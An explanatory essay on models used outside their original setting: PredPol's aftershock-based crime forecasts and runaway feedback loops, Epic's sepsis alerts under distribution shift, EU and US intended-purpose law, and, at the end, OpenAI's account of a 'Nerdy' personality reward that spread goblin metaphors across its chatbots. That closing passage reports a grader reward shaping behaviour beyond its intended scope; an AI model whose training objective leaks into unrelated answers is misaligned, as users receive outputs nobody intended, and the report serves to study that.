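Police records, like medical bills, have gaps, since a burglary that nobody reports never enters the files. In the early 2010s the American company PredPol began selling software that used such records to forecast where crime would happen next. The software's mathematics came from the study of earthquakes, and Benbouzid, in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, traces the algorithm to one that a French seismologist created.

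### Aftershocks and burglaries

After a large earthquake, smaller ones usually follow nearby, often at first and then less and less. Seismologists describe this with a self-exciting point process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more. The expected rate of events is a steady background rate plus a contribution from every past event, and each contribution shrinks with time. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (2020) gives the earthquake version as

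λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(t − tᵢ) h(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ) k(mᵢ)

Here λ is the rate at place (x, y) and time t, μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes. The effect of earthquake i fades with time (g) and distance (h), and grows with its magnitude mᵢ (k). According to *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017), the model has improved earthquake forecasts, and its parts have physical meanings that scientists can test.

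Burglary follows a similar pattern. A burglar who succeeds at one house may return or try neighbouring houses, so a break-in raises the risk nearby for a while. Criminologists call these later crimes near repeats. In 2011 the mathematician George Mohler and co-authors fitted a self-exciting process to residential burglaries in Los Angeles. *Statistical physics of crime* (2014) explains that the model is attractive because it estimates from the data how much crime is background and how much follows from earlier crimes, so nobody has to draw the hotspots in advance.

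Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe a simpler version for daily use. It divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and calculates a rate for each square n:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The tᵢ are the times of past crimes in that square. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime directly sets off, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades. Unlike the earthquake model, the crime model leaves out magnitude and distance, so every crime counts the same and affects only its own square.

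Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. Burglaries took place there two days ago and ten days ago. Today's rate is then

0.02 + 0.03e^(−0.2) + 0.03e^(−1) = 0.02 + 0.0246 + 0.0110 ≈ 0.056

That rate is equivalent to one burglary every 18 days, compared with one every 50 days from the background rate alone. A second square with a background rate of 0.05 per day and no recent burglaries ranks lower today. If a week passes without a burglary in either square, the first square's rate falls to about 0.038 per day and the second ranks higher. The software ranked every square this way and marked the top 20 for officers to visit.

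The software estimated μ, θ and ω from a year of records. It first calculated the probability that each crime was an aftershock. For example, the model would give a burglary in the first square today a 36% chance of being background crime, a 44% chance of being an aftershock of the recent burglary and a 20% chance of being an aftershock of the older one. The software then recalculated μ, θ and ω from these probabilities, and repeated both steps until the three values stabilized.

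### What the records leave out

Crimes cluster much as earthquakes do, but police cannot detect them as reliably as seismologists detect earthquakes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist then at the University of Utah, told Vice that seismologists have instruments everywhere and "wherever an earthquake happens, you'll find it" (quoted in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, 2026). Police learn of a crime only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it. In one American survey, 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research finding that people are more willing to report crimes when they see the police as just.

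Earthquake forecasts don't affect earthquakes, but a crime forecast sends officers to a place, where they may prevent a crime or record one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Either way, the forecast changes the data that the software learns from next. The data may also change when a model is moved to a new town or hospital, but the model did not cause that change.

### Accuracy in Kent, Los Angeles and Plainfield

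The trial in Kent, England, tested only whether the forecasts were accurate. On 58 days in early 2013, the algorithm and a police analyst each chose 20 squares per shift in two districts, covering about 0.1% of the land. In Maidstone, the algorithm's squares contained 9.8% of the recorded crimes and the analyst's contained 6.8%. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%. In a similar test in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, they were 4.7% and 2.1%. The algorithm forecast recorded crime better than the analysts did, but more than 90% of recorded crimes happened outside its squares.

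The trials in three Los Angeles divisions also tested whether patrols based on the forecasts reduced crime. Each day a random draw decided whether a division's officers received the algorithm's map or an analyst's. The maps looked alike, and officers patrolled the marked squares when they had spare time. Mohler and colleagues then compared the number of crimes each day with the minutes of patrol in the squares. On the algorithm's days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4%. The effect on the analysts' days was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

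The researchers randomised the maps but not the patrol time, which weakens this evidence. Officers have fewer spare minutes on busy days, so high crime could coincide with low patrol time even if the patrols prevented no crime. A plain count of crimes avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, there were 346 burglaries and car crimes on the algorithm's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62 days. Two of the researchers, both founders of PredPol, later accepted that their data could not show that the algorithm had reduced crime more than the analysts had. Three of their co-authors sat on PredPol's board of advisors.

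Other results are mixed. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones of Atlanta that tried PredPol in 2013, and rose in zones without it. Judging by the report, the police did not choose the zones at random, so other differences may explain the gap. A randomised trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

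Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol's software but rarely used it to direct patrols, so journalists could check the forecasts without wondering whether officers had prevented the crimes. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with the city's crime reports. Only 0.6% of the forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault matched a reported crime in type, place and time. For burglary the figure was 0.1%.

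Those percentages are low partly because the software made so many forecasts. It issued 80 a day in a city with little more than one relevant crime a day. If each crime had matched one forecast, the success rate would still have been only about 1.4%. A fairer measure of the model is the share of crimes it predicted, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. This is close to the result in Maidstone, although the two tests used different numbers of squares and types of crime. The low percentages matter more to a police chief deciding where to send officers. An officer who went to every square marked for burglary would have had a burglary to prevent about once in a thousand visits.

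### A simulation of drug policing in Oakland

Accuracy tests like these compare forecasts with recorded crime, so they can't detect bias in the records. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records of drug arrests with an independent measure of drug use. They combined a national health survey with a simulated population of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Drug use appeared to be fairly even, but in 2010 police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

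Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records. It would have sent officers to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. The extra records raised later forecasts for the same places, which widened the gap between the targeted squares and the rest of the city.

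PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive told Mic that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. Lum worked at HRDAG, a human rights research group, and answered in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because they could check the police records against a survey. She argued that any model trained on uncorrected police records would have the same problem. PredPol's objection and Lum's reply are both fair. The simulation shows what the algorithm does with badly skewed records, but the 20% was an assumption, and burglary records may be much less skewed.

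### Runaway feedback in an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that feedback can mislead the police even when officers record every crime they meet. They imagined one officer, two districts and an urn containing a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Every morning someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other district add no balls that day.

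Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to district A and an 11% chance in district B. The urn starts with 50 balls for each district. On the first day, the chance of a new ball is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 for A and 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055 for B. B's expected share of the new balls is therefore 0.055 / 0.105, or 52.4%, which is also its true share of the crime. As B's share of the urn grows, its expected share of the new balls rises above its share of the crime.

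| B's share of the urn | Chance of a new A ball | Chance of a new B ball | B's share of new balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.055 | 52.4% |
| 60% | 0.040 | 0.066 | 62.3% |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.099 | 90.8% |

B's expected share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the existing ones, so its share tends to keep rising. In the end the officer goes only to B, although A has nearly as much crime. If the two districts had identical rates, the final split would depend on the starting balls and chance in the early draws, and the police would never learn that the districts were alike.

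The proof concerns the long run. Leaving chance aside, B's share in this example would take more than 180 years of daily visits to reach 60%. The shift is faster when the districts differ more or old records are discarded sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimated drug crime in two Oakland districts, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and removed 1% of the balls each day, much as PredPol discarded old records. Within 1,000 simulated days, the busier district was receiving all the patrols, although it had only 57% of the crime.

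### Arrests during the Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from real patrols in the Los Angeles trial. It compares arrests on days when officers used the algorithm's maps with arrests on days when they used the analysts' maps. The table adds up the paper's figures for the three divisions, with one division's counts adjusted because it had fewer algorithm days.

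| | Black | Latino | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole divisions, analysts' days | 2,245 | 2,470 | 755 | 5,470 |
| Whole divisions, algorithm's days | 2,164 | 2,447 | 714 | 5,325 |
| Marked squares, analysts' days | 82 | 67 | 20 | 169 |
| Marked squares, algorithm's days | 182 | 112 | 32 | 326 |

Across whole divisions, Black people made up 41% of those arrested, whether the algorithm or the analysts chose the squares to mark. Inside the marked squares, there were nearly twice as many arrests on days when the algorithm chose them. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's squares having more crime than the analysts' squares. Arrests per reported crime were similar or lower. The Black share of arrests inside the squares was also higher on the algorithm's days, at 56% compared with 49%, but there were so few arrests that the difference could be due to chance.

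The study found no sign that the algorithm made arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. It could not show whether arrests under both methods were already biased, and it had no data on people whom officers stopped but did not arrest. It also offers little evidence about runaway feedback. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime, and days were randomly assigned to the algorithm or the analysts, so any distortion that built up in the records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues warn against assuming the same result for software that uses arrests or drug offences.

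### Safer data and proposed corrections

Burglary and car theft are safer to forecast than drug possession or public drinking because victims usually report them to the police, whether or not a patrol is nearby. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research finding that victims and witnesses account for around 80% of crime reports and police at the scene for about 6%. Records of drug possession and public drinking depend far more on where officers look.

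If residents' reports have the same weight as officers' discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' urn model sends about 60% of patrols to Oakland's busier district instead of 100%, which is close to the district's true share of crime, 57%. This assumes that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes. But when Ensign and colleagues tested PredPol's actual algorithm with residents' reports included, its forecasts still seemed prone to runaway feedback.

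Victims' reports can also be biased without any feedback. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation by Nil-Jana Akpinar and others based on Bogotá, Colombia. The simulation used only crimes that victims reported, and the models still marked too few hotspots in districts where people reported less. Residents of those districts would get less protection than they need, the opposite of the harm in Oakland.

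Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for feedback by filtering the data that goes into the forecasting software, without changing the software itself. The police discard a larger share of the crimes officers discover in districts they visit more often. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, and in 1,000 days an officer visits one 900 times and the other 100 times, finding 90 crimes and 10. Discarding 90% of the first figure and 10% of the second leaves nine crimes in each, which matches the districts' equal crime rates. In simulations the filter brought patrols close to the true crime rates. It does not correct for crimes that victims don't report.

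Mohler has added a penalty to the model for policing racial groups unequally, which makes its forecasts less accurate. Other researchers build estimates of under-reporting into the forecast. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern gives the police a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many crimes went unreported.

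Policing without an algorithm may be no fairer. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol's method with ordinary hotspot policing, which sends officers where past crime was highest. Hotspot policing also produced feedback. PredPol's method was more accurate and, on average, less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it might eventually become the more biased of the two. In some runs the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods. A city can't assume that Oakland's results apply to it, and would need to run a similar simulation on its own records.

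### Police use and the law in 2026

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a similar product, but told The Markup that it had not bought the forecasting model's code. Police are still trying new systems. *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news report from 24 Канал, says that the University of South Florida and the police in Sarasota began a pilot in February 2026 that forecasts crime to help plan patrols. It also says that in June the British government launched PoliceAI, a national centre for police software in England and Wales, with £75 million over three years. Much of that software is for tasks other than forecasting, such as searching video.

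Blogspan's *Predictive Policing* summarises an investigation by Liberty Investigates and WIRED into at least 23 models that Britain's Avon and Somerset police force had built, some to score places and others to score people. Auditors found that a burglary model had been less than 10% accurate over three years. They could not assess the models properly because they could not find the source code or a list of the variables.

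Some American agencies now make forecasts about individuals from data unrelated to reported crime. According to Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, the news site 404 Media reported in September 2026 that Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass tips to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person or from their personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. It also generally does not cover aftershock models, because they score squares on a map. Police in the EU may therefore still use a model like PredPol's, subject to other laws, even though runaway feedback can occur without information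 about any individual.

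## A sepsis warning model in new hospitals, and the rules on intended purpose

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Antibiotics and fluids can stop it if doctors act early, but its first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose records software many American hospitals use, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. They wanted to use the model for roughly the purpose Epic had built it for, unlike the Arkansas officials who had turned a payment classification into hours of care, and the main change was where it was used.

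### The test at Michigan Medicine

Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Michigan Medicine, part of the University of Michigan, was not among them. In 2021 Andrew Wong and co-authors published the first independent test, covering 38,455 stays at Michigan by 27,697 adults in 2018 and 2019. The counts come from a press summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model sent alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the septic patients, or 67%.

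Researchers usually judge such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's own documents gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

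Epic replied that Michigan had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It also said the researchers' threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have caught any of the cases the model missed. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain the 0.63. Epic also argued that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a better argument, because one early diagnosis can save a life. The figure amounts to one such patient for about every 38 stays with an alert.

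The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives another reason for the gap. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Part of the problem was what the developer had chosen to predict, as with the spending forecasts that hospitals used to measure need.

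### Alerts that come after the doctor

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing more closely in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, including those after the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.62 when they counted only scores before that point. When they also excluded scores after a doctor had ordered a test or treatment that suggested sepsis, it fell to 0.47, which is no better than chance. Some decline is normal because early scores are based on less information. But the model, which was meant to alert doctors to sepsis, used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

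All three calculations used the same hospital and model, yet the AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.47. Epic and Michigan also used different definitions of sepsis, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure the effect of moving the model to a new hospital. To isolate that effect, somebody would have to apply one definition both at Michigan and at the hospitals whose records Epic used.

Alerts also came late in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, where most patients were Hispanic or Black and many were poor. The model detected 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window. Half of the septic patients who triggered an alert already had sepsis when the alert appeared.

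An imperfect alert can still help if it prompts someone to act. Epic responded to Kamran's study by citing published evidence that the model had benefited patients elsewhere, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. In 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and co-authors published a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland in which alerts went to emergency doctors and a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist together, so the faster treatment can't be attributed to the model alone.

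### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the unadjusted version at three hospitals near Boston.

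| Test | Version | AUC per stay | Patients with an alert who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | 0.63 | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | First | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Second, adjusted | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Boston area, 2024 | Second, unadjusted | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The middle two rows compare both versions on the same patients, so the improvement they show is solid. The other rows are based on different definitions of sepsis or different methods. The second version was also better than the first at predicting sepsis before doctors had recognised it. Even so, staff at the four systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

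The second version did best at hospitals where most sepsis patients already had the condition in the emergency department. It did worse at the two large referral hospitals, whose patients were sicker and more often developed sepsis later in their stay. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 health organisations still used the original.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

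Let x be all the data a model receives about a patient, such as age, pulse and test results, and let y be whether the patient has sepsis. A new hospital can differ from the old one in three basic ways.

In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same inputs x still have the same chance of sepsis. A cancer centre, for example, may have many patients with very low white-cell counts, who were rare in the model's training data. The relationship between x and sepsis still holds for these patients, but the model may have learned it badly. The first Epic model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

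In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. Sepsis occurred in 7.1% of encounters at Oregon Health & Science University and 2.2% at MetroHealth. Suppose that a model catches 60% of cases at both and gives a false alarm for 10% of other patients. The share of its alerts that are right would be

0.071 × 0.60 / (0.071 × 0.60 + 0.929 × 0.10) ≈ 31%

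in Oregon, and by the same sum only 12% at MetroHealth. The AUC would be identical at the two hospitals, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would not see the difference in workload.

In concept shift, the same input indicates a different probability of the outcome. For example, an order for antibiotics is much stronger evidence of sepsis at a hospital where doctors give them only when they suspect an infection than at one where surgeons give them before every operation.

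Real events mix the three. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which left a sicker mix of patients, and a fever with low oxygen was now often caused by a virus. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not check how many of the extra alerts were correct.

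### A bound on error in a new domain

Mathematicians have worked out how far a model's error can grow when it moves. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and co-authors proved that

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + d + λ

Here ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) are the shares of patients that model h gets wrong in the old and new hospitals. λ is the smallest sum of the two error rates that any single model of the same type could achieve. The distance d is the largest difference, over all pairs of models of that type, between how often the pair gives different answers in one hospital and in the other.

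To prove this, let g be the best joint model. In the new hospital, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most d higher than in the old hospital, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. So the error of h in the new hospital is at most its error in the old hospital, plus d, plus the errors of g in both hospitals, which sum to λ.

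Suppose a model gets 8% of patients wrong in its old hospital, d is 10% and λ is 4%. Its error in the new hospital is then at most 22%, though it could be 5%. The new hospital can estimate d before it uses the model, from patients' records without their diagnoses. To estimate λ, it has to know which of its own patients had sepsis, and with enough of those diagnoses it could measure the model's error directly. If concept shift makes λ large, d may still be close to zero, so the hospital could miss the problem by checking only d.

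The basic bound also counts every mistake equally, which makes it poorly suited to a rare disease. At Michigan, the first Epic model missed 1,709 cases and raised false alarms for about 6,100 other hospital stays, an error rate of roughly 20%. A model that never sent an alert would have missed every case, but its error rate would have been only 7%.

### An X-ray model that recognised the hospital

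Training a model on records from several hospitals can teach it to tell the hospitals apart, although it should also make the model less dependent on any one of them. In 2018 John Zech and co-authors trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Its AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

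About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from NIH, so a network could do well by identifying which hospital system an image came from. When the researchers trained networks to identify the hospital system, the networks were right for more than 99.9% of images. Clues included the metal markers that radiographers place beside the patient to show left and right. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for disease, gave an AUC of 0.86.

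Zech and co-authors then chose sets of images in which pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, and others in which it was ten times as common at one as at the other. The unequal sets improved the network's results on images from those two hospitals but not on those from Indiana. Testing on held-back images from the training hospitals could not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut works on those images too.

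### Local tests and silent trials

A hospital can test a model on its own patients' past records, using a definition of sepsis that its doctors accept and counting only the scores from before treatment began. The hospital also has to set its own threshold. To catch 60% of cases with the second Epic model, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while another of the four health systems needed 37. At 37, Michigan would have missed more patients.

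Small hospitals will get only a rough estimate of the share of sepsis cases the model catches. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year and a sepsis rate of 3% has 60 cases a year. If the model catches 36 of them, or 60%, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 72%.

Past records may not match what the software receives in real time, so a hospital can then run a silent trial, where the model scores current patients but nobody sees the results. This also keeps alerts from affecting the data. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the alerts were live, and an alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts could have helped create the cases the model predicted, much as police patrols can add to the crime records used to forecast crime. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the change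 of model, so any such effect was probably small.

The Boston hospitals ran the model silently. Tuttle and colleagues found that its AUC of 0.86 depended on using only one score from each stay. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. When they judged the scores hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from six to 24. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. With an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early alert often silenced a later one that mattered more. A silent trial can measure these effects, but it can't show whether doctors would act on the alerts or whether patients would do better.

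### Monitoring after installation

A model that passes these tests can still go wrong later, as may have happened during the pandemic. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixed rules for deciding when to replace a medical model and when to worry about the one in use. The first version appeared in March, and npj Digital Medicine published the study on 13 October, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast.

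AEGIS tests each retrained model on a fixed set of patients. It also gives each new batch of patients a drift score, the share of monitored inputs whose distribution has changed significantly. The retrained model is then approved, approved with extra monitoring, sent to clinicians for review, or rejected. A separate alarm covers the model already in use.

The researchers tested the AEGIS rules on a sepsis model, using records of 20,336 patients from one hospital. When they mixed in patients from a second hospital, the drift score rose from 0 to 0.41 and AEGIS flagged the model for extra monitoring. When they deliberately corrupted a large batch of data, the retrained model detected only 43% of sepsis cases, and AEGIS rejected it and issued an alarm.

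These were mostly artificial shifts, and the March version did not apply its own rules consistently. It was supposed to send a model to clinicians if the share of cases the model caught fell more than 1.5 points below the original 72.3%. It sent one model at 70.2% to clinicians but approved the next, at 69.7%. A drift score between 0.70 and 0.90 triggered nothing by itself, although lower and higher scores did. Afdideh and colleagues describe their thresholds as illustrative and expect each manufacturer to set its own. A harder problem is that the drift score detects only covariate shift. To detect concept shift, someone has to keep finding out which patients had sepsis.

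A fixed test set also favours the old domain. In a second trial, the researchers started with a model that outlines brain tumours and had been trained on scans from after treatment. They retrained it with scans from before surgery added. On a scale where 1 is a perfect outline, one retrained model scored 0.93 on a new batch of scans but fell from 0.74 to 0.71 on the fixed set of old ones, and AEGIS rejected it. The rejection was right for a hospital that scans patients after treatment but probably wrong for one that scans them before surgery.

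### Limits on operating conditions

Engineers of automated cars, by contrast, state in advance the conditions in which a system may operate. These limits, called the operational design domain, can cover the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. For instance, a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping allows the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The car must detect when it is about to leave these conditions and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop safely.

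Epic sets one such limit for its second model, advising hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it during that period, so the model could not give a reliable warning for them. A hospital can automatically check for a blood count, but a check for patients unlike those in the training data is much harder to write, because patients can be unusual in ways that nobody thought to list.

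### Intended purpose in European and American law

The EU's AI Act makes a similar idea law. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. A sepsis model would normally count as high-risk, because medical device law already requires an outside body to assess it. Its provider must develop it with data that reflect the setting where hospitals will use it. A hospital must follow the instructions and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data suit the intended purpose.

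Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, if a hospital buys software that estimates how long emergency patients will stay, so that managers can plan beds, and then uses the estimates to decide whom doctors see first, the hospital becomes the provider of a triage system. This rule does not apply to a second hospital that buys a sepsis model for the purpose and conditions in its instructions, however different that hospital's patients are. In that case, the law relies on the provider's data and on monitoring.

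These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally scheduled them to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

European data protection law also limits changes of purpose, but it governs the data and not the model. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, it considers how closely the old and new purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are and how the reuse could affect the people concerned. Scientific research generally counts as compatible if there are safeguards. A hospital that wants to train a sepsis model on treatment records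 must consider these factors, and it needs a separate legal ground because the records concern health. The assessment doesn't cover the model's accuracy, so a hospital can reuse its records lawfully and still produce a model that fails in other hospitals.

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent mainly from labels, advertising and other statements. Doctors may use a cleared device for other purposes, but the maker generally may not promote those uses without further clearance. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that supports a clinician's decision, provided the clinician can review the basis for its advice.

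In May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced the first FDA clearance for software that continuously monitors patients for sepsis, and noted that the agency had not historically overseen such tools. Developers at Johns Hopkins University report that the software has cut deaths by nearly 20%, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). A hospital that buys it still needs to know whether its patients and staff resemble those the figure is based on.

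Both sets of rules let a maker agree on changes in advance. The FDA can approve a plan that describes future updates and how the maker will test them. Updates within the plan then need no new application. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn.

### Models with no single purpose

These rules assume that a provider can name a product's use before selling it. The AI Act describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A doctor can paste a patient's notes into a chatbot and ask whether they suggest sepsis, although the chatbot's maker never offered it for that purpose. In the United States, the maker's knowledge that doctors do this is not enough by itself to show that it intends that use.

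Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document what their models can do and pass that information to companies that build on them. If a hospital turns a general chatbot into a sepsis detector, the hospital may become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help the hospital comply, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the hospital having to show that the system is safe without that help, although it knows far less than the maker about how the model was trained.

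Chatbots are also harder to test. Epic's model takes the same inputs every time and returns a score, so a hospital can count its mistakes. A chatbot's answer may depend on how the doctor words the question and which notes they include, and the maker may replace the model a month later. A hospital can avoid this problem by fixing one use, one version of the model and one form of question, then running that combination silently, as the Boston hospitals did. That would test the use the hospital has chosen, but not the questions doctors ask a chatbot on their own phones.

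## A reward for one chatbot personality that changed the whole model

A hospital that uses a chatbot to detect sepsis has chosen to give it a new use, but the chatbot's maker can carry an objective into new uses by accident, because a single model answers every kind of request. In 2026 OpenAI traced its models' odd habit of using metaphors about goblins to a reward it had designed for one optional style of conversation.

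The reward was part of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several outputs for each prompt, a grader (usually another program) scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. Training adjusts numbers inside the model, which also affect its answers to prompts that were never part of the grading.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, including one called "Nerdy", which added instructions for the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI also trained its models to follow such instructions, using a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style.

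OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the problem. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and staff began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those too. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming until there was a larger one with GPT-5.4.

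A second check showed that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions to be playful explained some of this. But mentions of goblins had become more common with successive models, so OpenAI suspected that something in the training was also encouraging them.

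Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures. (This figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were.)

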